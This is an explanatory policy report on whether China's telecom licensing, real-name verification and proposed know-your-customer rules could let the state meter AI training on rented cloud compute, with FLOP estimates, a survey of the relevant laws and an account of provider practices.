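# Chinese cloud licensing and real-name rules as a way to meter rented AI compute

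## What would it mean to meter rented AI compute in China?

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Many developers rent these chips instead of buying them. In China, a company that rents out computing power generally needs a telecom licence and must verify its customers' identities. A few large companies, led by Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine, earn most of the revenue from AI cloud services. This raises the question of whether the state could meter AI training through the companies that rent out chips, in the way that an electricity company records how much power each named household uses.

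Metering rented AI compute means recording who uses how much of it. Those records alone don't show what customers do with the compute. A cap would also need a rule that forbids training jobs above a stated size or requires permission for them.

### What a training job is

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds in text cut into small pieces (tokens), has the model predict each next token, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A training job runs this process continuously on many chips. Running the finished model to answer people's requests is called inference.

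Researchers measure the size of a training job in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token. According to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion).

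The same table lists the job at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip, or about 318 years for a single chip. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, which works out to roughly eight weeks. The chips have to exchange intermediate results throughout, so with current methods they need to be close together on a very fast network. Large training runs therefore happen in big data centres rather than on machines scattered around offices.

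Other Chinese training jobs are similar. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes how the food delivery company Meituan trained a 560-billion-parameter model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, using tens of thousands of chips. China Telecom trained models of 105 billion to over a trillion parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips, and its *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) mentions clusters of thousands of devices. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* that Meituan has since produced a 1.6-trillion-parameter model without any Nvidia hardware.

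Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, better chips and longer runs. Runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, though Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than roughly nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer who waited to start would have better chips and methods.

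Many training jobs are small. In the *Buy versus Build* table, further training of an existing 9-billion-parameter model took eight chips about a week, or 1,350 chip-hours. Further training of a 70-billion-parameter model took 192 chips and about 76,000 chip-hours. A meter that detects only thousands of chips running for weeks will miss jobs like these. Whether that matters depends on whether the regulator is worried about people creating the most capable models or adapting existing ones.

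### Why count compute at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that a government trying to follow AI development would find compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or people. Large clusters are hard to hide. The paper's example is 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Amazon, which draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips can also be counted and their speed measured, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Finally, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one customer's job cannot do another's at the same time. A published algorithm, by contrast, can be copied for free and cannot be recalled.

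Their remaining argument, that very few firms make advanced chips, applies less well to China. The firms they mean are foreign, above all Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so that bottleneck gives Washington more leverage than Beijing. If Beijing has a bottleneck of its own, it is the companies inside China that already hold the chips.

Compute also matters to Chinese developers because they are short of it. When MiniMax released its M4 model in December 2026, its founder Yan Junjie scored it 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). When compute is this scarce, deciding who gets chips gives considerable control over which developers can train which models.

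Training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better methods get more out of the same FLOP. Finding a data centre also does not show which models run inside it. As Sastry and colleagues point out, the owner has to monitor and report how customers use the machines for others to learn this, which explains the interest in owners.

### Ways to obtain compute

A developer in China can get compute in roughly four ways, and the supplier's position differs in each. The billing units in the table come partly from CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a survey of AI computing services by the research institute of China's telecom ministry.

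| Way of obtaining compute | What the customer gets | Usual basis of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Own the chips | Its own servers, in its own building or in racks in someone else's data centre | Purchase price; for rented space, racks, floor area and bandwidth |
| Lease whole servers | Physical machines for its sole use | Number of machines and length of the lease |
| Rent a cluster from a cloud | Many linked chips, which the cloud company operates | Card-hours (one chip for one hour) |
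| Buy model output | Answers from a model that the supplier runs | Tokens |

Rented AI compute here means leased servers and cloud clusters, which fall between owning chips and buying tokens. A company that owns its chips rents at most the floor space for them, from a landlord who can read the electricity meter but has no business reason to know what the servers are doing. A supplier that sells tokens runs the model itself and can count every request, but its customers are using a finished model, not training one.

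According to CAICT, AI companies now get compute mainly through cloud services, and renting racks and bare servers is an older model that no longer suits AI developers. CAICT also reports that providers are starting to charge by the finished task, such as a training run, instead of by time. If that practice spreads, invoices would begin to show what the compute was for.

### Identity, quantity, purpose, intervention

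A regulator might want to know who rents a cluster, how much compute they use, and what they use it for, and to be able to stop them. A country can have some of these abilities without the others. Separating them this way follows *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which examines what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, mainly with the United States in mind, and judges how feasible each task is.

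Identity means tying an account to a real person or company. A real-name rule does this at a basic level by requiring the provider to verify customers before serving them. Know-your-customer duties, which come from banking, also require the provider to assess a customer's risk and purpose, and sometimes who ultimately owns it. Heim and colleagues consider rigorous checks likely feasible for AI because so few customers ask for enough chips to train a frontier model. Identity checks are harder to apply when a company uses its own chips, since there is no outside customer to identify. Alibaba and ByteDance, for example, rent out chips and also train their own models. Heim and colleagues argue that a large firm should not escape oversight by classing its usage as internal.

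Quantity is the easiest of the four. Multiplying the rented cluster's computing power by the rental time gives a compute budget, without anyone having to look inside the job. This budget limits how large a model the customer could have trained, even if all of it went to training. Providers have the necessary data because they use it for billing.

A card-hour is not a fixed amount of computing, because it depends on the card and how heavily it is used. By the rule of thumb above, Meituan's LongCat-Flash took about as many FLOP as DeepSeek-V3, but it used tens of thousands of chips for up to 30 days, which is several times DeepSeek's chip-hours if all of them ran throughout. A regulator who counted only card-hours would therefore rank the two jobs very differently from one who counted FLOP. Rules elsewhere have used FLOP. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked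 in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

It is harder to tell what rented compute is used for than how much is used. The same thousand chips can train one large model, train several small ones or serve a chatbot to the public, using the same amount of compute. Size helps as a first filter, since few customers want tens of thousands of linked chips for anything but training a large model. Large training runs also have a recognisable pattern: the chips work at a fairly constant rate, communicate with one another in regular ways and exchange little data with the outside internet. Software trained on such signals has distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues cite that result with some caution, which is warranted because the researchers who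 produced it ran most of the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate would give a regulator many false reports. Classification also gets harder when a customer tries to disguise its work. Learning details such as the training data requires inspecting the customer's code and files.

A regulator also cannot assume that heavy use means training. CAICT writes that training accounts for over 70% of current demand for AI compute and that inference will take over 70% in future. But the same document cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that inference would already make up 72.6% of China's AI compute in 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile, which suggests that the split is poorly known. Even a single developer's use can be hard to classify. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 reportedly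 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

Cutting off a whole account is technically simple. The provider controls the machines and can refuse a customer, slow a job or switch it off, and providers already cut off accounts routinely. They cannot currently stop one particular model while leaving the customer's other work alone unless they look at the customer's code or data. Usage records that are good enough for statistics, or for finding out afterwards who did something, can also arrive too late to enforce a cap. Meituan finished its main training within 30 days, so a regulator who received usage figures once a month might learn of such a job only when it was over.

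### The state bodies involved

Responsibility for compute in China is spread over several authorities:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses telecom, data centre and cloud businesses, and in 2025 it issued an action plan to link the country's computing centres into one network.
- The provincial communications administrations regulate telecom companies in each province and work under MIIT.
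- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is MIIT's research institute and gives it technical support.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, steers where data centres go, notably through a programme that shifts computing to the energy-rich west.
- The National Data Administration, which sits under the Commission, makes data policy and publishes figures on AI use, such as the more than 140 trillion tokens a day that it reported for March 2026.
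- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and reviews chatbots and similar services before they open to the public.
- The police, under the Ministry of Public Security, investigate online fraud and enforce network security rules.

The Chinese authorities got their powers over cloud companies for reasons other than AI training. Licensing is meant to keep order in the telecom market by controlling who may operate and on what terms. The real-name rules are meant to fight fraud and let the authorities trace unlawful content or a security breach to a person. The official catalogue that defines the data centre business dates from 2015, years before the first chatbots like today's, and the duties that CAICT cites from it are to provide machine rooms, supporting facilities and security safeguards. A provider can meet all of these duties without knowing whether a customer is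 training a model.

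## Which companies need a telecom licence to rent out AI compute?

Under Chinese law, a company that rents out servers or cloud capacity is usually running a telecom business, which requires a licence. This requirement comes from the Telecommunications Regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2000 and last amended in 2016. The regulations define telecom broadly, as sending or receiving voice, text, data, images or any other information by wire, radio or optical systems. They divide it into basic telecom, which covers public networks, data transmission and phone calls, and value-added telecom, which covers services that companies provide over those public networks. Cloud computing is classed as value-added telecom.

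The Regulations leave the full list of services to a catalogue that MIIT can adjust and republish. The short list printed with the Regulations still includes voicemail and value-added fax, but not data centres. A company that uses new technology to try out a telecom service missing from the catalogue only has to file a record with its provincial regulator. Whether a company needs a licence to rent out AI chips therefore depends largely on whether the service fits a category already in the catalogue.

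### Category B11

MIIT issued the current Catalogue of Telecommunications Services in December 2015, effective 1 March 2016. It replaced a 2003 edition that, according to Conventus Law (2016), no longer matched the technology it regulated. MIIT amended the Catalogue in June 2019, but only to add 5G mobile service (Chen Yao, Jiang Xiaoniao and colleagues, 2020, in *A Legal Guide to the Internet Data Center Industry*, a collection from the law firm Zhong Lun).

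Category B11, the data centre business, covers using machine rooms to house, maintain, configure and manage customers' servers. It also covers renting out servers, database systems and storage space, and arranging communication lines and bandwidth for customers.

The 2015 edition added cloud computing to B11 under the name "internet resource collaboration service", as the law firm DWT (2016) noted. A company offering this service uses equipment in a data centre to provide data storage and the means to develop, deploy and run internet applications. Customers access the service over the internet or another network, and can start at any time, use what they need and scale up when they like.

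Neither part of the definition mentions AI or computing power. MIIT wrote the cloud part with websites and apps in mind, and its list of uses doesn't clearly include training a language model, though the list ends with "and other services". The older wording about renting out servers fits AI compute better because AI servers are a type of server.

A B11 licence can cover the whole category, only the cloud part, or everything except the cloud part. The regulator marks any restriction in brackets on the licence, so an outsider can tell whether a company may sell cloud services. The licence also lists the company's legal representative, area of operation and expiry date, but has no standard entry for the type of chips the company rents out.

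### Provincial and cross-regional licences

A company that operates in one province gets its licence from the provincial communications administration, while one that operates in two or more needs a cross-regional licence from MIIT. For data centres, regulators count the provinces where the machine rooms are, not where the customers are, according to *风起“云”涌，互联网数据中心（IDC）不可不说的“秘密”（二）* (2020), a briefing on data centre permits by Chen, Dong and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun. A company with one very large cluster in Inner Mongolia could therefore serve customers all over China on a provincial licence, while a much smaller company with machine rooms in two provinces would have to apply to MIIT.

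The conditions for getting a licence are modest. MIIT's Licensing Measures of 2017 require registered capital of 1 million yuan for a provincial licence and 10 million for a cross-regional one. The applicant also needs suitable staff, premises and a technical plan, and must not be on the regulators' list of dishonest telecom companies. The regulator decides within 60 days, and the licence lasts five years.

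Private companies have been able to apply for a licence under a settled procedure since 1 December 2012, when an MIIT notice on access to the data centre market took effect. In 2020, the Han Kun lawyers still referred readers to the notice's implementation plan for how regulators judge an applicant's premises and facilities. Provinces add their own conditions. MIIT let cross-regional applicants use rented machine rooms, but Shanghai required companies to own theirs and let only companies limited to cloud services rent the racks. A rule like Shanghai's suits a compute lessor less well than a traditional data centre operator, because a lessor may own expensive servers but keep them in someone else's building.

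Until recently, foreign companies were largely unable to get data centre licences. In *Navigating Regulatory Regime of Data Centres in China (I)*, a guide from the law firm Bird & Bird, Gong and Luo wrote that they had not seen foreign investors obtain one in practice, apart from a route for Hong Kong and Macao companies with stakes of up to 50%. In 2024 MIIT began a pilot that lifted the foreign-ownership limits on data centres and some other value-added services in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. The ministry gave the first 13 approvals in February 2025. By June 2026 the total had reached 166, according to Xinhua's *166家外资企业获增值电信业务经营试点批复* (2026). In October an MIIT official said the ministry would study widening the pilot, the business newspaper Yicai (2026) reported.

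Xinhua also reports more than 3,100 foreign-invested telecom companies in China. These companies, like the 166, are spread over many kinds of value-added service, so neither figure shows how many companies hold a B11 licence.

### Clouds, landlords and companies with their own chips

A public cloud such as Alibaba Cloud is the simplest case, because it sells what the cloud part of B11 describes. From 1 January 2018, MIIT barred companies from continuing to provide the internet resource collaboration service without a licence for it.

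In November 2016 MIIT proposed going further, with separate rules for the cloud market. Its draft notice, published for comment, was aimed largely at foreign cloud companies that worked through Chinese licence holders. It would have barred Chinese companies from lending out their licences and their foreign partners from signing contracts directly with customers. MIIT seems never to have adopted it. The Zhong Lun lawyers' table of national data centre rules, which runs to March 2020, lists MIIT's 2012 and 2017 notices but no final version of this one.

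A landlord who supplies only a building and its services does not need a data centre licence. Gong and Luo say these services can include power, cooling, fire protection, monitoring and security. Renting out racks or servers does require a licence. Developers who keep their own chips in rented racks are therefore dealing with a licensee that has reporting duties, but if they take over a whole building and install the racks themselves, their landlord may have no telecom licence.

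A company doesn't need a data centre licence to train models on its own cluster, because the Regulations apply to running a telecom business and B11 describes services to users. AppInChina's *What is China's B11 (IDC) License and Who Needs One?*, a guide from a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, likewise ties the licence to running infrastructure for third-party users. It is less clear whether a company needs the licence if its cluster also serves its sister companies.

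The exemption leaves a large gap in any attempt to meter training through licences, because some of the biggest developers own a great many chips. Even Alibaba and ByteDance need licences only to serve outside customers, and have no telecom service to report when they train their own models on their own machines.

### Leasing bare AI servers

Compute lessors rent out whole AI servers, often for months at a time, and leave the customer to install and run the software. Gong and Luo read the rules as requiring a data centre licence to rent out IT equipment such as servers. In the first part of their briefing, the Han Kun lawyers also list server rental as a basic data centre service, along with hosting and renting out internet addresses.

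The Catalogue is less clear about where the data centre business begins. Its definition starts from the use of machine rooms, while leasing equipment alone is an ordinary commercial activity that needs no telecom licence. Renting out compute has elements of both. The lessor may own the servers but not the room that houses them, and it may or may not supply the network connection. The Catalogue has no test for how much of this a company must provide to count as a telecom business.

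Contracts don't settle whether a supplier needs a licence either. In 2025 the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, a research centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, rented AI compute from a Beijing company, Lanqi Zhisuan, under an "AI compute technical service contract". The supplier provides chips, bandwidth and storage, and restarts the servers, installs patches and upgrades software when the customer asks. The title suggests technical consulting, but most of these services appear in the B11 definition. A regulator would presumably look at the services rather than the title.

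MIIT came close to saying which companies need a licence, but did not quite say it, in a notice on data centre billing published on 4 December 2026. The notice is addressed to the provincial administrations, the three state telecom carriers, CAICT and data centre operators. In it, MIIT lists "intelligent compute", which companies bill by the card-hour, as a new form of data centre business, along with cloud servers, cloud storage and supercomputing. It also tells the provincial administrations to organise the compute service companies registered in their areas to carry out the notice's instructions.

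This is good evidence that MIIT regards rented AI compute as part of B11. But the notice is about accurate bills and doesn't state that every lessor of AI servers needs a licence. MIIT does not appear to have ruled on that directly. A lessor that also houses the servers and connects them to a network would find it hard to argue that it needs no licence, but it is unclear whether one that supplies only hardware needs one.

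### Reselling capacity

A reseller buys capacity from a cloud or data centre and sells it on. If it signs its own contracts with customers and provides the service in its own name, B11 covers what it does and it probably needs its own licence, even if it owns no chips. An agent who only finds customers for a licensed cloud may not need one, because the cloud still holds the contract and the customer's details.

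Resale matters for metering because each extra reseller can separate the company that runs the chips from the one that knows the customer. A cloud provider may have an accurate record of renting 1,000 chips to a reseller but not know who is using them.

MIIT has tried to limit this. In January 2017 it issued a notice that began a campaign against data centre and internet access companies operating without a licence or beyond the scope of their licence, and against what it called layer-upon-layer subletting. China Justice Observer's *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market* (2017) lists the notice as still valid. Later that year, the Licensing Measures made a version of the subletting ban permanent. Access companies must get their telecom services and resources from licensed carriers and may not sublet them to other access companies.

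It isn't clear that this ban covers AI chips. MIIT was worried that bandwidth and internet addresses were being resold so many times that nobody could tell who was behind a website. Elsewhere in the Telecommunications Regulations, "telecom resources" means scarce things such as radio frequencies, satellite positions and network numbers. A regulator could argue that a rented cluster is a telecom service and that subletting it to another provider breaks the ban. But the ban concerns sales between providers, so it would not stop a licensed reseller from selling to final customers.

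### What licensees have to do

A licensee must set up a network and information security department staffed by full-time specialists. The licensee also needs procedures for finding unlawful content, monitoring threats, handling emergencies and protecting user data, and it must assess the security of new services.

The Licensing Measures also require companies that provide access services to check their customers' identities and to refuse to connect websites that lack the required licence or registration. These companies must build a management system, link it to the regulator's system and send in data regularly. MIIT had asked applicants for such systems since the 2012 notice, so that it could trace an internet address to a customer. The systems were designed to find a website's owner, but a training job may not have a website.

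In the first quarter of each year, every licensee reports to the authority that issued its licence. The report covers the past year's business, changes to the network and staff, service quality, security measures and compliance with the licence. The authority can ask for other information. Most of the business information becomes public, apart from trade secrets.

Regulators check these reports through random inspections. They can review documents, visit the site, monitor the network or hire an outside body to do the inspection. The Telecommunications Regulations also require companies to provide accurate cost data "and other relevant materials" on request, but that power appears among the rules on prices, so it would be a weak basis for a general survey of AI training. The Licensing Measures offer a better basis because they let regulators run a market monitoring system and require companies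 to supply the data for it.

### Penalties

The penalties are much heavier for operating without a licence than for neglecting the duties that come with one.

| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Running a telecom business without a licence or outside its scope | Order to correct; loss of the illegal income; a fine of three to five times that income, or 100,000 to 1 million yuan if the income is under 50,000 yuan; suspension of business in serious cases |
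| Forging or transferring a licence | Loss of the illegal income; a fine of three to five times that income, or 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it is under 10,000 yuan |
| Breaking licence terms, obstructing supervision, neglecting the access duties or falsifying the annual report | Order to correct and a warning; possible fine of 5,000 to 30,000 yuan |
| Failing to file the annual report by an extended deadline | A place on the public list of badly run telecom companies |
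| Serious cases of spreading banned content, attacking networks or disrupting the telecom market | Loss of the licence |

A fine of 30,000 yuan (a few thousand US dollars) is trivial for a company that rents out thousands of AI chips. Other laws can impose larger fines, and where the Cybersecurity Law sets its own penalty, that penalty applies instead of the one in the Licensing Measures. The public lists probably worry companies more than the fines do. A company and its senior managers normally stay on the dishonesty list for three years, and the company cannot get a new licence in that time. Carriers and access providers must also consider the lists when deciding whether to connect a company.

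Regulators can also enforce the rules through the carriers. China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom may not supply network access or other telecom resources to anyone who runs a telecom business without a licence. An unlicensed cloud provider would therefore have trouble getting network access on a large scale. The rule is less effective against a lessor whose customers arrange their own connection.

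### What the regulator learns from a licence

Licensing gives MIIT and the provincial administrations a list of the companies that may rent out compute. Because companies apply for the data centre business city by city, the regulators also know roughly where the machine rooms are. They can inspect these companies and suspend or close some of them. A country without a system like this would have to find the providers before it could meter their compute.

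The list includes companies and places but not training jobs. Licensees have no standing duty to report how many chips a customer has rented, how long a job ran or whether the customer was training a model.

Regulators could require more of licensees without a new law, because the Licensing Measures let them attach special requirements to a licence. Licensees must report each year on how they have met these requirements. In principle, a requirement could cover large AI customers or even impose a cap. But breaking a licence condition normally brings only the small fine, unless the regulator treats the breach as operating outside the licence's scope.

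The Regulations also limit a telecom regulator's access to a customer's work. Only the police, the state security authorities and prosecutors may inspect the content of communications, and only for national security or a criminal investigation. Providers may not pass that content to others on their own initiative. It is uncertain whether code and training data on a rented server count as communications, since the State Council wrote the rule for messages and phone calls. If they do, MIIT could ask a cloud provider how many chips a customer rented but could not order it to open the customer's files.

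## What do the real-name rules reveal about a cloud customer?

Licensing identifies the companies that may rent out compute. A regulator depends on the real-name rules to learn the names of those companies' customers. The rules give the provider a fairly trustworthy company name, but they don't require the provider to find out who owns the company, who else uses the chips or what the chips are for.

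### The law that names cloud services

The most specific rule is in the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, which took effect on 1 December 2022. Article 21 requires telecom businesses and internet service providers to obtain a user's real identity when signing an agreement with the user or confirming a service. If the user refuses, the provider "must not provide the service" (不得提供服务). The article lists cloud services (云服务) in the same item as server hosting, space rental, domain name registration and content delivery. The article sets no minimum size, so it covers a student who rents one small server as well as a company that rents thousands of AI chips.

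Companies often cite an older rule in the Cybersecurity Law, now Article 26, which was Article 24 until amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, the article covers network access, domain names, phone lines, publishing services and instant messaging, but doesn't name cloud services. A cloud provider could still come under it by giving customers network access, though that question has mattered little since 2022.

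The amendments also raised fines and added an article on AI, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). The new Article 20 commits the state to building computing infrastructure and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment". It does not require cloud providers to monitor or report AI training.

Article 21 of the 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law is broader and requires telecom and internet companies, banks, hotels and car rental firms to check their customers' identities and turn away anyone who refuses. For a public cloud, this adds little to the fraud law.

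It is less certain whether the real-name rules cover compute lessors. The fraud law lists hosting and cloud services but not the leasing of bare servers, and Article 21 binds only telecom businesses and internet service providers. Article 21 probably covers a lessor that houses the servers and connects them to a network. It may not cover one that delivers hardware to the customer's own building, for the same reasons that such a lessor may not need a licence. If it doesn't, the lessor would still have a name on the contract and the invoice, but no telecom rule would govern how carefully it checked that name.

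The penalties give providers good reason to take the real-name duty seriously. Breaking the terms of a telecom licence normally brings a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, but a provider that neglects real-name checks risks a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan under Article 41 of the fraud law. In serious cases, the fine can reach 5 million yuan, and the authorities can also suspend the provider's business or revoke its licence. The managers responsible can be fined up to 200,000 yuan each.

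The rules may become stricter. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures that would require "dynamic verification" of users' account information, as Mok (2026) reported in *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*. This presumably means checking the information again after an account opens. The draft concerns internet information services, so it may not apply to a company that only rents out chips. A draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law from January 2026 would put the police in charge of preventing cybercrime and require telecom and internet providers to help. Its stated purpose is also to fight crime and does not mention managing compute.

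### How a company verifies itself at Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba Cloud customers must verify their identity before they can buy, renew or use most services, according to the company's *Identity verification overview*, which cites the fraud law and the Cybersecurity Law. Individuals can also verify accounts, but they get a narrower range of products.

Alibaba Cloud's guide to enterprise verification describes four methods a company can choose from. All four use Alipay, the payment service, and two need the company's legal representative, the person a Chinese company registers as authorised to act for it.

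| Method | What the company supplies | Who has to act | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face scan | Company name or registration code | The legal representative | A few minutes |
| Bank deposit | Company bank details and a photo of the business licence | Any employee | 1 to 7 business days |
| Legal representative's Alipay account | Photo of the business licence | The legal representative | 1 to 3 business days |
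| Company's Alipay account | Photo of the business licence and the legal representative's ID number | Someone who can use that account | 1 to 3 business days |

For the face scan, the legal representative uses a phone camera and a personal Alipay account, and an automated system completes the verification. For the bank deposit, Alibaba Cloud sends a small sum to the company's account to check that the account is genuine. The employee who handles this also confirms their own identity through Alipay. Alibaba Cloud's *Verify your identity using an enterprise Alipay account* states the ID number requirement for the last method.

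Each method gives decent evidence that the company exists and that someone with authority, or at least with access to its accounts, approved the application. A stranger would find it hard to register in the name of a well-known AI developer. But the guide lists no questions about shareholders or how the company plans to use the servers. A legal representative can be an employee with no stake in the company.

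The company's main identifier is its Unified Social Credit Code, which the state gives every registered organisation. When an acquisition or restructuring moves an account to a company with a different code, the customer has to change the verified identity, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Change a business entity or update a company name*. One company can verify up to ten accounts, and more if its account manager agrees. These accounts all carry the same code, so Alibaba Cloud should be able to add up everything one legal entity rents. Subsidiaries have their own codes, so adding up a corporate group's usage would require ownership information.

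Foreign companies use Alibaba Cloud's international site. To use data centres in mainland China, they submit their country of registration, company name, registration number and address, and images of their registration certificate. The review takes a day or two, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Who is required to complete real-name registration*. This check provides somewhat weaker evidence than a face scan because it relies mainly on documents.

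Other providers have similar rules. Huawei Cloud also bars unverified customers from buying cloud services in mainland China, according to its *Real-Name Authentication Overview*. SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI platform, won't let unverified users add money to their accounts or request invoices.

### Website filing

Identity verification is separate from website filing, which many cloud customers in China also have to complete. Anyone who runs a non-commercial website must file it with the telecom authorities, and a commercial website needs a licence from the provincial communications administration. Alibaba Cloud's *General Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for the filing and the licence.

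A filing shows the authorities who runs a website. A training job has no such filing, and one for the developer's public chatbot would include no information about the chips behind it. Domain names go through a separate check, and a single Alibaba Cloud account can hold domains that belong to several organisations. A regulator who relied on filings would therefore miss training jobs and could mistake a website's owner for the company that pays for the servers.

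### What providers keep

Neither Article 21 of the fraud law nor Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law sets a period for keeping identity records. Alibaba Cloud customers cannot remove a completed verification without closing the account, so the record should last at least as long as the account, but it is less clear how long it is kept after the account closes.

The best-known retention rule, Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, requires network operators to log the operating status of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep those logs for at least six months. Lawmakers wrote it to help investigate attacks, and it doesn't mention chip use. Even if a provider's logs did show a training job, six months might be too short. A developer can release a model long after training it, and if a regulator only starts looking then, the provider may already have deleted the logs.

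The provider can delete the customer's own files sooner. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Product Service Agreement* (2018), the company deletes data when the customer tells it to, or after a buffer period once the service ends, unless the law or the authorities require otherwise. By the time of an investigation, the provider may know who rented a cluster but no longer have the training data or the model.

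### Who can demand the records

Several authorities can demand a cloud provider's help, each for particular purposes:

- The police and state security agencies can require technical support and assistance to protect national security or investigate crimes, under Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law.
- In fraud cases, Article 26 of the fraud law requires internet providers to help promptly when the police lawfully collect evidence.
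- In terrorism cases, internet companies must provide technical interfaces and help with decryption, as Mok (2016) noted in *PRC Anti-terrorism Law*.
- Telecom regulators can inspect whether providers carry out their duties under the fraud law, which include the real-name checks.

Alibaba Cloud's general terms allow it to disclose customers' data when the law requires it or when administrative or judicial bodies request it. The *Product Service Agreement* has a similar exception for confidential information, which includes information about customers. These clauses protect Alibaba Cloud if a customer complains about a disclosure, but they don't give authorities any new powers.

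MIIT has a weaker legal basis than the police for using identity records to study AI training. It could look at the records to check that a provider verifies its customers, but Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law allows departments to use information obtained through their cybersecurity duties only for cybersecurity. MIIT would do better to rely on its licensing powers.

A customer may not learn that the authorities have demanded its information. Sinnet, the Chinese company that runs Amazon's cloud region in Beijing, promises to tell customers about legal orders unless the law or the authorities forbid it. Police outside China have a much harder time getting customer information. Alibaba Group generally tells them to send a legally binding request through treaty or diplomatic channels, and it reserves the right to reject requests that conflict with Chinese law.

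All of these powers depend on a request, and none of the real-name provisions requires a cloud provider to send the state its customer list regularly. Providers do have to report security incidents and pass on leads about fraud. The systems that link access providers to the telecom regulator may also carry some customer names, because regulators use them to trace internet addresses. But the identity rules give a provider no reason to tell anyone about a company that rents a large cluster and breaks no law.

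### Owners, end users and purposes

The state can probably find a customer's owners, but it would have to look outside the cloud company. Article 15 of the fraud law requires banks and payment companies to identify their customers' beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, so a company that verifies itself through a bank deposit has already been through a stricter check at its bank. Article 17 also requires the finance, telecom, market regulation and tax authorities to share information about companies that open bank accounts. Officials could take a company name from Alibaba Cloud and use these records to trace its owners. They would have to do this case by case, and the provider might never know that two of its customers have the same owner.

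Finding the end user is harder when a reseller is involved. Alibaba Cloud's terms forbid customers to rent out its services or software without permission, but also include rules for customers who build products on its servers and sell those products to others. Alibaba Cloud treats all the resulting use as the customer's own and deals only with the customer. This is sensible for deciding who pays and who is liable, but for a regulator it means that one verified name can cover an unknown number of users.

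A reseller may know who its customers are. If it provides a cloud service, Article 21 of the fraud law also applies to it, so it must check their identities. A regulator would still have to match those names with usage data from the company that runs the chips.

The identity articles do not require a cloud customer to state a purpose. A provider's sales staff will often have a good idea of it, since few customers order thousands of linked chips without a long conversation, but these laws do not require the provider to record or verify what its staff learn.

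### Know-your-customer rules for compute

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed more demanding checks for the United States. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI compute, while China had required cloud providers to do so for almost a year. The proposal goes well beyond verifying identity and, unlike the Chinese rules, aims to help enforce US export controls and give the government early warning of powerful models.

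The scheme starts with a threshold in total FLOP, which a provider can estimate from its billing data. Egan and Heim suggest starting at roughly the compute that developers had used for models such as GPT-4, and revising the threshold as training methods improve. Only a handful of models would have reached the initial threshold at the time.

Customers don't always know in advance how much compute they will use, so the provider would keep a running total and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much as one.

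That expectation depends on the threshold. If it were 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the revoked US executive order, the first warning would come at 5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3's training took about one-fifteenth of that. A Chinese regulator who wanted to detect training runs of that size would need a much lower threshold, which would cover more customers and more of the borderline cases that Egan and Heim hope to avoid.

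Above the threshold, the provider would collect much more than a company name and a business licence. The proposed list includes directors, board members and beneficial owners. Egan and Heim follow US financial rules in defining beneficial owners as people who control a company or own at least 25% of it. Customers would say what they want the compute for, and where relevant the provider would look into anyone they sublet it to. The provider would then watch for usage that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as what looks like training by a customer that said it would run finished models.

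Providers would also compare customers with "high-risk" profiles set by the government and report any matches. Some of the suggested warning signs would make sense in any country, such as unclear funding or a request for far more compute than current leading models need. Others are specific to US foreign policy, such as ties to a "country of concern", which for the US government means chiefly China. The Chinese government would have to decide which AI developers it was worried about and then write its own list.

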